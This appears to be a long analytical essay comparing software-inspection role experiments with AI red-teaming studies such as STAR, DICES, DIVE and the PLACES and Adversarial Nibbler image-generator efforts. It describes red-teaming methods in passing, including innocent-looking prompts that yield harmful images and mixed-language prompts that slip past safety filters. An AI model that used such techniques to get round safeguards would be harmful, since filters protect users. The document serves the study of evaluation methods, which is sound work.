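Assigned roles can help a team by making each member more diligent. Someone who has to write a test for every requirement, for example, can't skip the dull ones. Roles can also lead members to notice defects that the others overlook. Only the second effect is a reason to give people different roles, because if roles worked only by increasing diligence, three testers would do as well as a tester, a designer and a user.

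The two effects can look the same in a team's results. Suppose three readers each have a 25% chance of finding any given defect. By the formula for independent reviewers, the team finds about 58% of defects. If a role makes everyone more careful and raises each person's chance to a third, the team finds 70%. Suppose instead that the roles divide the defects into three equal groups, one per reader, and each reader has a 65% chance of finding a defect in their own group and a 5% chance of finding any other. Each reader still finds 25% of defects on average, but the team finds 68%.

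Team scores would improve by almost the same amount in both cases. Individual scores would help distinguish the two, because they rise in the first case and stay flat in the second. This is also why some researchers concentrate on teams. In *Using Inspection Technology in Object-oriented Development Projects*, Laitenberger, Atkinson and El Emam (2000) expect a role to give its reader a high chance of finding some defects and a low chance of finding others, so they don't necessarily expect individuals to improve.

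At NASA, individuals did improve on the everyday documents. In 1995, their scores rose from 24.6% to 32.1%, which by the same formula would alone have raised a three-person team's score by about 11.5 percentage points. The actual increase was 14.2 points. In 1994, better individual reading accounts for about 7.8 of the 8.6 points gained on the everyday documents. On the NASA documents, it accounts for 3.1 of the 6.0 points gained in 1995 and none of the 1.2 gained in 1994. That leaves between one and three points in each case for differences between the roles. The calculation is rough because it treats all defects as equally hard to find, but it suggests that most of the gain on everyday documents came from diligence or practice.

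A direct test would give every reader a role and compare teams whose members share a role with teams whose members have different roles. Both kinds of team would get the same boost to diligence from having a role, so any advantage for the mixed teams would have to come from the differences between their roles.

### The Swedish students

In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) came close to running this test. They assigned 30 master's students at Lund University to read as users, designers or testers, ten to each role, and balanced the groups for experience. Half of each group read the cash machine document, and the other half read the garage document.

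The students in the three roles found similar numbers of defects at similar speeds, and they tended to find the same ones. In each document, the students found 24 different defects in total, and students in all three roles found ten of these. The defects found did not differ significantly between roles. Regnell and colleagues concluded that combining roles may not give better coverage than using a single one, and called for more studies.

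They also published a table of the defects each student found, which lets us compare teams with the same role to teams with different roles. On the garage document, three students would find 14.3 of the 30 defects on average, whether their roles were the same or different. On the cash machine document, they would find 15.0 of the 29 defects with the same role and 15.4 with different roles. Mixing the roles therefore added less than half a defect on average. The cash machine figures leave out one student whose finds are missing from the table.

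This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the roles lead readers to find different defects, but it comes from a small group. Regnell and colleagues ran a simulation to check whether 30 students were enough, and concluded that the experiment could have detected relatively small differences. That seems too optimistic, because the simulation had ten readers in each role inspecting the same document, while the real experiment had five. Even with ten, it could reliably detect a difference only when a role changed the chance of finding a defect by more than 30 percentage points, or more than 20 when detection rates were low. The average student found only 25% of the defects. The experiment makes a sharp division of labour between the roles unlikely, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

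An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Ciolkowski and colleagues tested 51 people at a German university in 1997, also with the cash machine and garage documents. According to Regnell and colleagues' summary, both individuals and simulated teams found more defects with roles than without. But when the researchers sorted the defects into five classes, readers in the three roles did not differ significantly in how many of each class they found. The roles helped people find more defects without making them specialise, as one would expect if roles mainly improve diligence.

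### Evidence that roles reduce overlap

*Perspective-based Reading of Code Documents at Robert Bosch GmbH* (Laitenberger and DeBaud, 1997) reports a study in which 11 professional developers inspected code from three perspectives. Readers with different perspectives found few of the same defects, but this is not enough to show that the roles were responsible. If two readers each find a quarter of the defects independently, only about one in seven of the defects found by either will be found by both, even if the readers have identical instructions. To show that roles reduce overlap, a study has to find less overlap between readers with different roles than between readers who share one.

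Two experiments in Brazil show that chance can easily look like specialisation. In *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project*, Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004) had 36 undergraduates inspect the cash machine and garage documents, first with a checklist and then with a role. Roles did not significantly improve individual or team results. Individual students found only 13.8% of the defects with a role, compared with 11.7% with a checklist, even though practice should have helped them the second time.

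Fabbri and colleagues thought the roles mostly complemented each other, because readers in each role found some defects that the others missed. However, the defects found with only one method changed from one experiment to the next. In the second experiment, students with roles found eight defects in the garage document that students with a checklist missed, compared with at most one in the first. People who each find about one defect in seven will produce different lists even with the same instructions.

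Defect-based reading, a related method, provides better evidence that instructions can make readers find different defects. Inspectors look for a class of defect, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types, instead of taking on the role of a user or tester. Porter and colleagues tried it on two groups of 24 participants at the University of Maryland in 1995. Regnell and colleagues recount that the readers found more of the defects their instructions targeted than people using a checklist or no method, and about as many of the others. A later experiment on 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, an American telecommunications company, had the same results.

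Three European experiments did not clearly confirm the results of the two earlier, successful ones. In 1999 Will Hayes combined all five in a meta-analysis, which favoured defect-based reading on average but found that the effect varied widely in size. He noticed that the people in the two successful experiments knew the documents' notation better. One of the documents described a cruise control system, and cruise control was then more common in American cars than in European ones. The data could not test these explanations, so they are guesses, but they fit the idea that telling people what to look for helps most when they know enough to recognise it.

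The instructions may also need to differ more than those for the three classic roles of user, designer and tester. All three roles work through the same requirements, so all three are likely to run into a contradiction between two requirements. In the railway-signalling experiment by Littlewood and colleagues, some students read code while others ran the program, and the two groups missed very different faults. The roles of code analyst and tester at Bosch Telecom may also have differed more than the Swedish students' roles did.

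More detailed instructions are not always better. In a Norwegian experiment with 48 people, summarised by Regnell and colleagues, Sørumgård compared the NASA roles with a version that explained more fully how to apply them. Readers given the fuller version took longer and found no more defects.

### What counts as a defect

All these percentages depend on a list of defects that the researchers treated as complete. The list for the garage document had 27 entries at NASA, 30 in Sweden and 32 in Brazil. So the true total is uncertain even when defects are planted, because the document's writers also make unintended mistakes.

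Researchers have differed in how they score reported problems that were not on their list of known defects. Regnell and colleagues counted them as false alarms to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, though they accepted that a few might be real. In the German experiment with design diagrams, Laitenberger and colleagues added real new defects to the list and rescored everyone's work. The stricter rule could hide some of the benefit of varied roles, because reviewers get no credit if their role leads them to a kind of problem the researchers had not thought of.

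### Experience, education and learning style

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned roles with little regard for who was best suited to them. They also recorded the readers' experience, which gives some idea of how much their background matters.

Years of experience in a role made little difference to how well the NASA developers performed in it. Some of the less experienced developers seem to have followed the method more closely. One told Basili and colleagues, "It really helps to have a perspective because it focuses my questions." A more experienced developer said, "I reverted to what I normally do." Laitenberger and DeBaud likewise found no significant difference between developers who knew the programming language or the type of product and those who did not, but their study had only 11 participants and could have detected only a very large difference.

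Regnell and colleagues also summarise a 1998 experiment by Forrest Shull with 66 participants. People with little or moderate experience found significantly more defects with roles than without them, but highly experienced people did not. Good instructions can apparently replace some of what people learn on the job, which makes roles more useful to an organisation that can't recruit experts.

Inspectors' field of study may matter more than how long they have worked. For *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections* (2008), Jeffrey Carver, Nachiappan Nagappan and Alan Page had more than 70 professionals at Microsoft inspect a requirements document. Those with degrees in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than computer science graduates. People who had written requirements in their jobs also did better, but having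 a higher degree made no significant difference.

This supports recruiting people from outside the usual discipline, but it does not quite support mixing them with insiders. If outsiders are better at the task, a team made up entirely of outsiders might do best. The researchers also could not assign degrees at random, and someone who gets a job at Microsoft without a computing degree may be unusual in other ways.

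Anurag Goswami and Gursimran Walia gave software developers a questionnaire about learning style, meaning how a person prefers to take in information, such as through pictures or words. They then combined the developers' individual inspection results into simulated teams. Teams with varied learning styles found more faults than teams with similar ones. This is closer to the comparison the role experiments need, because it varies the mix of people on a team and not only the individuals.

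None of this work shows whether racially diverse or mixed-gender teams find more defects. A degree in history is training, and a preference for diagrams is a habit of thought. Neither is a demographic trait, and an organisation can ask about both directly. The studies do support the more general claim that who reads a document can affect what they find, but only for characteristics with an obvious connection to reading technical documents.

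For a manager who already has a team, the choice of roles depends on how the roles help. If they mainly make people read carefully, the manager can give everyone whichever role works best, without trying to cover every viewpoint. If they make people notice different things, the manager has to spread different roles across the team and make sure that no important viewpoint is missing. Anyone who writes structured instructions for AI red teamers faces the same choice. A simple test is to give two people the same role and a third a different one, then check whether the pair's lists overlap more with each other than with the third person's, though it would take many such trials to rule out chance.

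## Google DeepMind's test of demographic matching in red teaming

In the software experiments, researchers changed reviewers' instructions and paid little attention to who the reviewers were. In January 2024, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a method called STAR ("SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming"), in which they gave people detailed instructions for attacking a chatbot and also varied who carried them out. The study comes close to directly comparing demographic composition with assigned perspectives, but it had a control group only for identity, because everyone who attacked the chatbot received instructions.

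### How the exercise worked

The 313 participants all lived in the United States. 225 attacked the chatbot and 286 rated other people's conversations, so most did both, though nobody saw the same conversation twice. Participants produced 8,360 dialogues with one of the company's models, averaging about 16 turns each. The researchers paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush or choose easy targets.

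Software wrote each attacker's instructions by filling in a template, mostly with values chosen at random. The instructions had up to five parts:

- a rule from the company's safety policy that the chatbot should break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- an ordinary use to imitate, such as looking up information
- a topic, which the attacker chose before starting
- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target.

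The target could be a race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White), a gender (female, male or non-binary) or a combination such as Black women. These instructions are more like defect-based reading than perspective-based reading, because they specify the kind of failure to look for.

Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks, and other people carried out the rest. Weidinger and colleagues expected members to know the insults and stereotypes aimed at their group better than outsiders do, and so to write attacks more like those of real malicious users.

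Two raters then read each dialogue, scored it on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their scores in writing. Medical professionals rated the dialogues on medical rules, and fact-checkers rated those on public discourse. When the chatbot's target was a demographic group, the raters normally belonged to it. If the two scores were at least two steps apart, a third person read the dialogue and both explanations, then gave another score.

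To test whether matching made a difference, the researchers gave some dialogues about demographic groups to mismatched raters. In-group raters alone judged 59% of these dialogues, out-group raters alone 24%, and both 17%. The researchers report no similar test of the specialists, so the study can't show whether doctors rate medical answers better than laypeople.

### Matching made a difference to rating

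| | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who judged the hate-speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters who judged the stereotype rule broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

(The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.)

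Only the gap on hate speech is statistically significant, but this does not show that matching matters for hate speech and not for stereotypes. The two gaps differ by about six points, and the published p-values imply that each gap is uncertain enough that chance could explain the difference.

In-group and out-group raters also differed in what they objected to, as well as in how lenient they were. In-group raters more often flagged indirect references to their group and "positive" stereotypes, which would include a remark that Asian students are naturally good at maths. Out-group raters more often objected when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark. They were also more likely to mention a refusal or disclaimer when explaining why a dialogue was acceptable.

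The latest version of Weidinger and colleagues' preprint, from October 2024, gives conflicting figures for the two rules combined. The out-group rate is 30% in the text, 39% in a table and 38% in an appendix, while the in-group rate is 45% throughout. None of the three out-group figures fits the separate rates for each rule, because a combined rate can't be lower than both of them. If out-group raters judged each rule broken about 41% of the time, the combined gap between the groups is about four points, not the 15 that the text implies. The figures for each rule are safer to rely on.

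The nine-point gap also calls for caution because each rater gave nearly 60 ratings on average, so a few unusually strict people could have produced much of it. The test that Weidinger and colleagues name, a difference of proportions, doesn't account for this because it treats every rating as separate evidence. Analysts of the Phoenix juries had to correct for a similar problem.

The matched raters' instructions stated that members of a group are the best judges of harm to it "due to their lived experience", and named the groups whose perspective they should take. These raters therefore had an assigned perspective as well as a demographic match. If the mismatched raters did not get the same encouragement, some of the gap may come from the instructions. A better-controlled experiment would give both kinds of rater identical instructions, and then perhaps ask some out-group raters to rate the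 dialogues on the group's behalf.

### Eliciting a failure and recognising one

Attacking a chatbot and rating its replies require different skills. An attacker has to find words that get past the chatbot's safeguards, while a rater has to recognise that a reply is insulting, which may depend on knowing the history of a phrase. An attacker can elicit a coded insult, fail to notice it, and give up.

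Weidinger and colleagues found that identity clearly affected how people recognised hate speech, but found no effect on how well they elicited failures. This is a reason for an organisation that can recruit only a few members of a group to employ them as raters first. People outside the group can also follow instructions to attack a model, but they won't report failures they don't recognise.

The evidence on attackers is weaker than it looks, though. In-group attackers were slightly worse at getting the chatbot to break the assigned rule and somewhat better at getting it to break any rule. The second gap, at six points, is larger than some effects reported in other studies, and a bigger study might have confirmed it. It is also unclear who judged success. The official raters judged only the assigned rule, whereas attackers also reported whether the chatbot had broken others. The "any rule"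 figures may therefore rest on the attackers' own reports, in which case they reflect both skill at attacking and readiness to see a violation.

More importantly, the success rates don't show whether in-group and out-group attackers found the same failures. The researchers expected in-group attackers to write more realistic attacks, but this also remains untested, because an attack can be realistic and fail. They could have tested both by comparing the content of in-group and out-group attacks on the same target.

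### What the instructions accomplished

To see what subjects the dialogues covered, Weidinger and colleagues plotted each one on a map, with similar conversations close together, and divided the map into 20 clusters. They also included samples from two earlier exercises with more open-ended instructions, one by the AI company Anthropic and the other at DEF CON, and real conversations that users of a Google model had flagged because the model behaved badly.

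The researchers published the number of dialogues in each cluster. Combining some of the clusters gives these shares:

| Subject | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and racial bias, racism | 42% | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Medicine and wellbeing | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Crime and malicious acts | 4% | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 0.4% | 3% | 25% | 3% |
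| Everyday advice, software and images | 1% | 1% | 1% | 44% |
| *Largest three clusters together* | *56%* | *52%* | *43%* | *55%* |

STAR's instructions clearly steered its attackers, who spent far more of their effort on bias and medicine than people in the other two exercises did. The main exception is a separate cluster of hateful remarks about groups, which made up about 10% of STAR's dialogues and 9% of Anthropic's. Testers with open-ended instructions had already thought to ask for overt hatred, and the topics they had neglected were mostly bias and stereotypes.

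Within its chosen area, STAR also spread attacks fairly evenly across the targeted groups. The exceptions were non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, who received fewer attacks because the researchers could not recruit enough of them to do the matched work. With demographic matching, a shortage of raters from one group limits how much testing that group gets, even when plenty of other raters are available.

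Random assignment also let the researchers look for failures that depend on a combination of race and gender. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a chatbot produces stereotypes in 30% of conversations about White men or Black women and in 20% of those about White women or Black men. If there are equally many conversations about each of the four groups, the rate is 25% for each race and each gender, so the difference appears only when the combinations are compared.

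Weidinger and colleagues similarly found that no single race or gender was significantly more likely to be the subject of hate or stereotypes. But a statistical model that included combinations of race and gender fitted the results significantly better than one that treated them separately (p = 0.004 for hate and 0.016 for stereotypes). Further exploratory analysis suggested that the chatbot did worse on some, but not all, groups of women of colour.

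However, matched raters judged most of these dialogues, so Black women mostly judged the dialogues about Black women, and White men mostly judged those about White men. If some groups of women flag more readily than White men do, the results would show an interaction even if the chatbot treated everyone alike. Comparing only the out-group ratings, or having one mixed panel rate a sample of dialogues about every group, would help separate the chatbot's behaviour from the raters' standards.

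### Whether STAR covered more ground

According to the paper's abstract, the instructions improved "coverage of the risk surface", meaning the range of ways a model can do harm. One passage in the body says that STAR's dialogues covered the map with less clustering than the others, but the map's caption describes coverage and clustering as similar. The discussion claims only that structured instructions gave more control without causing more clustering.

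The cluster counts don't support even the modest claim very well. STAR's three largest clusters hold 56% of its dialogues, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON, so STAR was the most concentrated of the three exercises by this measure. Its instructions were meant to concentrate effort on certain harms, so this isn't a fault in them, but it means STAR's coverage was better only within the area its designers chose.

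The map is also a limited measure of coverage because it records what people talked about, including conversations in which the chatbot behaved well. A hundred conversations about racism could expose a hundred failure modes or none. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the map may pick up differences in writing style between chatbots, and that they compared existing datasets instead of varying one factor at a time. The exercises used different models, people and tasks. For example, DEF CON's contestants spent a quarter of their effort on passwords and private data at least partly because of the credit card challenge.

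A better test would give half of one pool of attackers STAR's instructions and the other half an open brief, have them all attack the same model, and count the distinct failures each half finds. For now, the comparison with real users gives some idea of what all three exercises missed. Nearly half of the conversations users flagged concerned everyday advice, software or images, which made up about 1% of each exercise. Some of these complaints were probably about unhelpful answers rather than dangerous ones. STAR's attackers also couldn't upload documents, which some systems allow. But STAR's instructions, like DEF CON's fixed list, steered people only towards harms the designers had already thought of.

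### Whether stricter raters are better raters

In-group raters judged the hate-speech rule broken more often, but the published rates don't show whether they were more accurate. Suppose 45 out of 100 dialogues really break the rule. Out-group raters flag 41, of which 35 are real violations and six are false alarms. In-group raters flag 50. If 44 of those are real, they have caught nine more violations with no additional false alarms. If only 35 are real, they have caught no additional violations and raised nine more false alarms.

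Weidinger and colleagues defend in-group raters on two grounds. They regard lived experience as expertise, comparable to a doctor's knowledge of medicine. They also argue that affected communities should have priority in judging what is offensive to them. These grounds correspond to Coyne's two roles for ratings, evidence and authority.

The argument from expertise can be tested. If in-group raters recognise coded insults that others miss, they should be able to explain them. Researchers could show those explanations to out-group raters and ask them to score the dialogue again. A rater who had never heard of the insult would probably change their score. If most raters didn't, the disagreement would be about values or the meaning of the rule rather than knowledge.

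The argument from authority doesn't depend on such a test, because if a group's own judgement decides what counts as an offence against it, in-group raters can't collectively be wrong. But members of a group often disagree, and somebody still has to choose which members to ask. The raters were also applying a company's rule, which forbids content that "promotes or encourages hatred". A rater could be the best possible judge of whether a story about slavery is hurtful and still be mistaken about whether it promotes hatred.

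Many disagreements in STAR were about this kind of question. Some raters thought a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, while others thought it only described the stereotypes. Some excused the chatbot when the attacker had tricked it. Agreement among all the raters was 0.50 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The arbitration step was designed for such cases. In one, the chatbot had told a user who complained of discrimination that "not all white women are racist". One rater thought it should not have singled out white women, and the other thought it should not call anyone racist because of race or gender. The arbitrator saw some merit in both points but decided that the chatbot had not broken the rule, because it had acknowledged the user's experience and contradicted the stereotype.

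An arbitrator has to read the minority's reasons, which a majority vote ignores. This may help reviewers whose objections would get little attention in a discussion, as happened to people of colour with unusual views on the Phoenix juries. The raters never met and did not learn the arbitrator's decision. But Weidinger and colleagues assessed arbitration by reading the explanations, which they found thoughtful, and did not test whether it led to better verdicts than a vote. Arbitrators were also matched to the targeted group, so no one had to persuade a rater from outside that group.

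The harm from false alarms depends on how the company uses the flags. An engineer who reviews each flag will lose some time on the false ones, but a model trained directly on the flags may learn to refuse harmless questions about race. The STAR paper describes a trial of a method and reports no resulting changes to the chatbot, so it offers no evidence about whether the company acted on the flags.

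### Crowds, experts and majority votes

An earlier Google project had shown that a diverse panel is not always stricter. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 Americans of different races, ages and genders to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most rating projects.

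The company's own safety experts also rated the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts rated 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd rated them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts are not necessarily right, since they write the company's guidelines and will naturally find more breaches of them. Even so, a majority vote of the diverse crowd would have flagged far fewer conversations than the experts did.

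The vote is part of the reason, because only a third of the individual ratings were "unsafe" and the objectors were therefore outnumbered on most conversations. If a group makes up a fifth of the panel and every member objects, the conversation still passes unless many other raters agree. Deciding by vote can therefore discard the objections that a varied panel was recruited to supply.

Objections can also be mistakes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, reexamined the DICES ratings to find out why raters disagreed. For each rater, they built a simple set of rules, such as "the user asks for advice and the chatbot changes the subject", that predicted when that person would say "unsafe". They compared these rules with a set built from the experts' ratings.

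Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something vile, even when the chatbot replied properly. Others disagreed about matters the guidelines left open, such as whether the chatbot should change the subject or correct the user, and whether it should ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic. STAR's out-group raters, who objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user, may also have been interpreting an unclear rule. STAR's rating form included a reminder to judge the chatbot and not the user, which should have kept raters from marking the chatbot down for what the user said.

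Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied with friendly remarks about nature and a question about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with college degrees considered this unsafe, but those with no more than a high school education did not. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the majority had rated safe. Demographic groups can therefore have different standards even on ordinary subjects that have little to do with insults to a group.

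Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that identity causes these differences. They suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that a concern from any group counts. But because the rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe, each addition produces more flags. Some will come from misunderstandings like the ones the researchers identified, so someone will need to check the flags.

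### Small average differences and particular blind spots

In a larger Google DeepMind study, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them. The dataset, DIVE, divides the raters roughly equally into 30 groups by gender, age and ethnicity.

The average differences were small. A randomly chosen woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 50% would mean no difference. For a Black rater compared with a White rater, the chance was 57%. For the youngest and oldest age groups, it was 50.3%, which is statistically significant in so large a study but of no practical use for choosing a panel.

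These figures are based on how harmful raters themselves found an image. When raters were asked how harmful other people would find it, the figure fell to 52% for gender and 53% for Black and White raters. People from different groups differed more in their own reactions than in their estimates of everyone else's. This hints that asking raters to consider other people can partly substitute for recruiting those people, although the study did not check whether the estimates were right.

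Small average differences between groups can hide larger disagreements about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five, drawn either from one group or from all other raters, and recorded the images that one panel would usually flag and the other would usually pass. Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category (about 6%) that the other panel passed. White panels passed 17 that the others flagged. Age made no large difference for violent or sexual images, but the youngest raters flagged more cases of bias.

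This analysis comes closer than STAR's to measuring overlap, because it identifies individual images that one panel catches and another misses. A team reviewing thousands of images would have good reason to care about 6% of them. The analysis still measures only recognition, since other people had already written the prompts and submitted the images.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared their raters with "policy raters", people trained to apply written safety guidelines. The policy raters passed many images that the diverse panel considered biased, as did two automated safety filters. The researchers suggest that diverse raters catch problems that existing checks miss. The policy raters' leniency appears to contradict DICES, in which the experts were stricter.

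Much of the contradiction may come from how the researchers chose the images. Each image already had six verdicts, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from policy raters. The researchers gave priority to images with three "unsafe" verdicts, then to those with two, so most of the policy raters had called these images safe. The sample therefore contained many images that policy raters had passed and someone else had objected to, which is bound to make policy raters look lax. The scoring also tended to make them look lax, because the diverse raters' verdict used the higher of each person's two harm scores, while the policy raters' verdict was a majority vote.

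Rastogi and colleagues also didn't know the policy raters' race, age or gender. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the two panels differed because of training or background. Separating the two effects would require trained and untrained raters from the same groups, all judging a random sample of images.

### Matching people and machines to groups

Companies increasingly use language models as raters, which raises the question of whose standards the models apply. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) found that models' ratings of offensive language matched White people's ratings more closely than Black people's. But it lists earlier studies with conflicting results, including one by Movva and colleagues that used DICES and found no group whose ratings the models clearly matched best.

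Much newer models have a similar problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a model's ratings preserve the pattern that a pool of human raters shares. Four models passed against the whole DICES pool, but only one passed when the test was repeated in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed with Latino raters. With so many groups, an occasional failure could be due to chance, and two of the three models are versions of GPT-5.6. But Aroyo and colleagues had found that Latino raters agreed with each other more than other groups did on one measure, which may make it easier to detect when a model departs from their shared view. In either case, passing against a mixed panel does not guarantee passing with each group in it.

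Some recent projects combine matched raters with written standards. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test in several languages, 12 raters in India and 15 in Singapore judged whether a model's answers encouraged harm in their country's legal and social setting. In borderline cases, they had to consult written standards on safety and cultural appropriateness. The standards should reduce disagreements about what the rules mean, and local raters can supply knowledge that the standards leave out. But each Indian language group had only four raters, so one person's taste can easily be mistaken for a community's view.

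## Red teaming by local communities and targets of stereotypes

Raters can judge only what they are shown. If nobody thinks to ask an image generator for a Ghanaian stew or a Hindu ritual, even a perfectly matched panel cannot catch its errors in depicting them. Some researchers have therefore asked members of neglected groups to write the tests. STAR found no clear advantage for matched attackers, but its attackers had instructions on which rule to break and which group to target, which left them less room to use what they knew.

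### Four universities and an open contest

For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues worked with 524 students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. The students submitted 26,139 examples of image generators producing harmful images. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, chose cities outside the capitals, such as Cape Coast in Ghana and Kano in Nigeria, because safety testing rarely includes people who live there.

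Each student typed a prompt describing a picture and looked at 12 images from several unnamed models. If an image was harmful, the student submitted it with the prompt and answered questions about the type of harm and the group it affected. The aim was to find innocent-looking prompts that produced harmful images. For example, a request for a horse asleep in ketchup can produce what looks like a dead horse in blood.

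That example comes from Adversarial Nibbler, an open online contest with the same kind of interface. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler*, report on its first round, in 2023, when anyone could compete for a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop. Judging by visits to the website, more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none in Africa. Rastogi and colleagues compared a larger collection from this contest with PLACES, the students' dataset:

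| | Adversarial Nibbler | PLACES |
|---|---|---|
| People who submitted examples | 104 | 524 |
| Examples | 3,025 | 26,139 |
| Different prompts | 2,396 | 20,553 |
| Languages detected | 21 | 25 to 55 at each university |
| Prompts mixing languages within a sentence | 42% | 20% |
| Prompts with a cultural reference | 74% | 58% |

The students used more languages, but a smaller share of their prompts referred to a particular culture. Rastogi and colleagues note that the students' references covered a wider range of subjects, including food, places, rituals and government, while the contest's were more often about art. Some of those art references were probably requests for a style. In the contest's first round, the words most closely linked to sexual images included the names of the artists Alphonse Mucha and Boris Vallejo. One enthusiast submitted about 37% of that round's examples, so a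 single person's habits could shift these percentages.

The breakdown by subject is also uncertain. A language model did the sorting, and it was almost always right about whether a prompt contained a cultural reference. But when the researchers checked its sorting by subject, they found that it had identified only a quarter of the few references to food.

The types of harm differed more clearly. In the contest's first round, participants labelled 55% of their examples as sexual and 27% as stereotypes. Among the students' examples, stereotypes were the most common type and sexual images made up only a small share. Indian students submitted relatively more examples about religion, while Ghanaian and Nigerian students submitted more about race and ethnicity.

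Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether mixing languages helps harmful prompts get past safety filters, which developers build mainly for English. They ran two filters on the mixed-language prompts and on English translations of them. Mixing languages made the filters inconsistent but let only slightly more prompts through overall. Perspective API passed a quarter of the mixed prompts whose translations it had flagged, but it also flagged nearly as many whose translations it had passed. The total share it flagged therefore barely changed, from 20.9% in English to 20.6% in mixed languages. The share flagged by ShieldGemma fell from 5.5% to 4.9%.

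### The cat's eye

At a training session, some Nigerian participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye that a model had generated from a prompt in Pidgin. They associated cats with witchcraft, so they thought the picture might frighten children or superstitious adults. Someone without that association would probably have seen nothing wrong with the picture, and it fit none of the categories listed on the submission form, which were sexual images, violence, stereotypes and hate.

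Students in Ghana and India described similar problems when they chose "other" on the form. One Ghanaian student objected to an image of a man waving with his left hand, which people there frown on, and another to an image of Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, which is taboo. A student in Karnataka asked for children greeting their elders with respect and expected to see a child touching an elder's feet, but the model drew a child shaking hands with an elderly person. Other failures were plain mistakes, as when a model drew a White man operating on a sheep after being asked for a surgeon from the Ewe, a Ghanaian ethnic group.

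Participants in the contest's first round had already found some of these kinds of failure. They had submitted images of people breaking Jewish and Muslim dietary rules, and had shown that models represented African and Asian landmarks less well than Western ones. The students added many more specific cases, such as people wearing sandals in a Hindu temple.

It isn't always clear that the model has done anything wrong. Some students asked for a broken mirror, which they considered a bad omen, and objected when the model produced one. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond to such requests. A ban on pictures of cats would be absurd, but a developer could reasonably stop a model from adding a cat's eye to a Nigerian children's story that didn't mention one.

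Whether such a finding is confirmed depends on who checks it. In the contest's first round, five professional raters checked each example. Participants had reported 407 images as stereotypes, but a majority of raters saw a stereotype in only three. Participants had reported 821 images as sexual, and a majority of raters agreed on 769. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and acknowledge that the raters were probably less diverse than the participants. In PLACES, lecturers at each university checked the submissions. They were more likely to understand a local objection, but they had coached the students who made it, so they weren't independent judges.

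There is little evidence on whether developers act on what these red teams find. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, write that the contest's second round helped Google "identify and mitigate" harms involving African terms, but they don't describe any change to a model. Rastogi and colleagues published the students' prompts for other developers to use, but don't report any model changes either.

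### Local people or coached people

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that involving people from different places and cultures increases variety more than collecting more prompts does. Their comparison can't establish this, because the students also had far more help than the contestants.

Before starting, the students attended workshops on AI harms and brainstormed prompts based on local metaphors and symbols. Lecturers then guided them daily, and the researchers gave the lecturers feedback at weekly meetings. The students were urged to draw on their own lives, their surroundings and the language they normally spoke. This instruction assigned a perspective to people who had also been recruited for where they lived. Each month the researchers shared examples of original prompts to encourage and overused ones to avoid, such as those with red paint.

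The organisers also paid the universities about $120 to $150 per person, while the contest offered mainly recognition. SJEC, a college in Karnataka, chose 150 students from more than 300 applicants for their interest and suitability, according to its web page *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*. The students and contestants also tested partly different models.

A larger collection will also contain more of the languages that people rarely use in prompts, even if its contributors are no more varied. If one prompt in 5,000 is in a particular language, the chance of finding at least one such prompt is 38% in a collection the size of the contest's (1 − 0.9998²³⁹⁶), 63% among 5,000 prompts, which is about what each university produced, and 98% in all of PLACES. The language-detection software also makes mistakes, and more prompts create more chances for it to identify a language that nobody used.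 The researchers could correct for size by repeatedly drawing 2,396 prompts at random from each university's collection and counting the languages in each sample.

Size can't explain differences in percentages, such as the larger share of Indian examples about religion. The differences between universities are the best evidence in PLACES that location matters, since all four ran broadly the same programme. But how each university managed its students evidently affected the results as well. The universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid per prompt, while those in India set weekly quotas. Only 0.3% of the Nigerian examples came with a written comment, compared with 21% of the Ghanaian ones, so the researchers left Nigeria out of their search for new kinds of harm.

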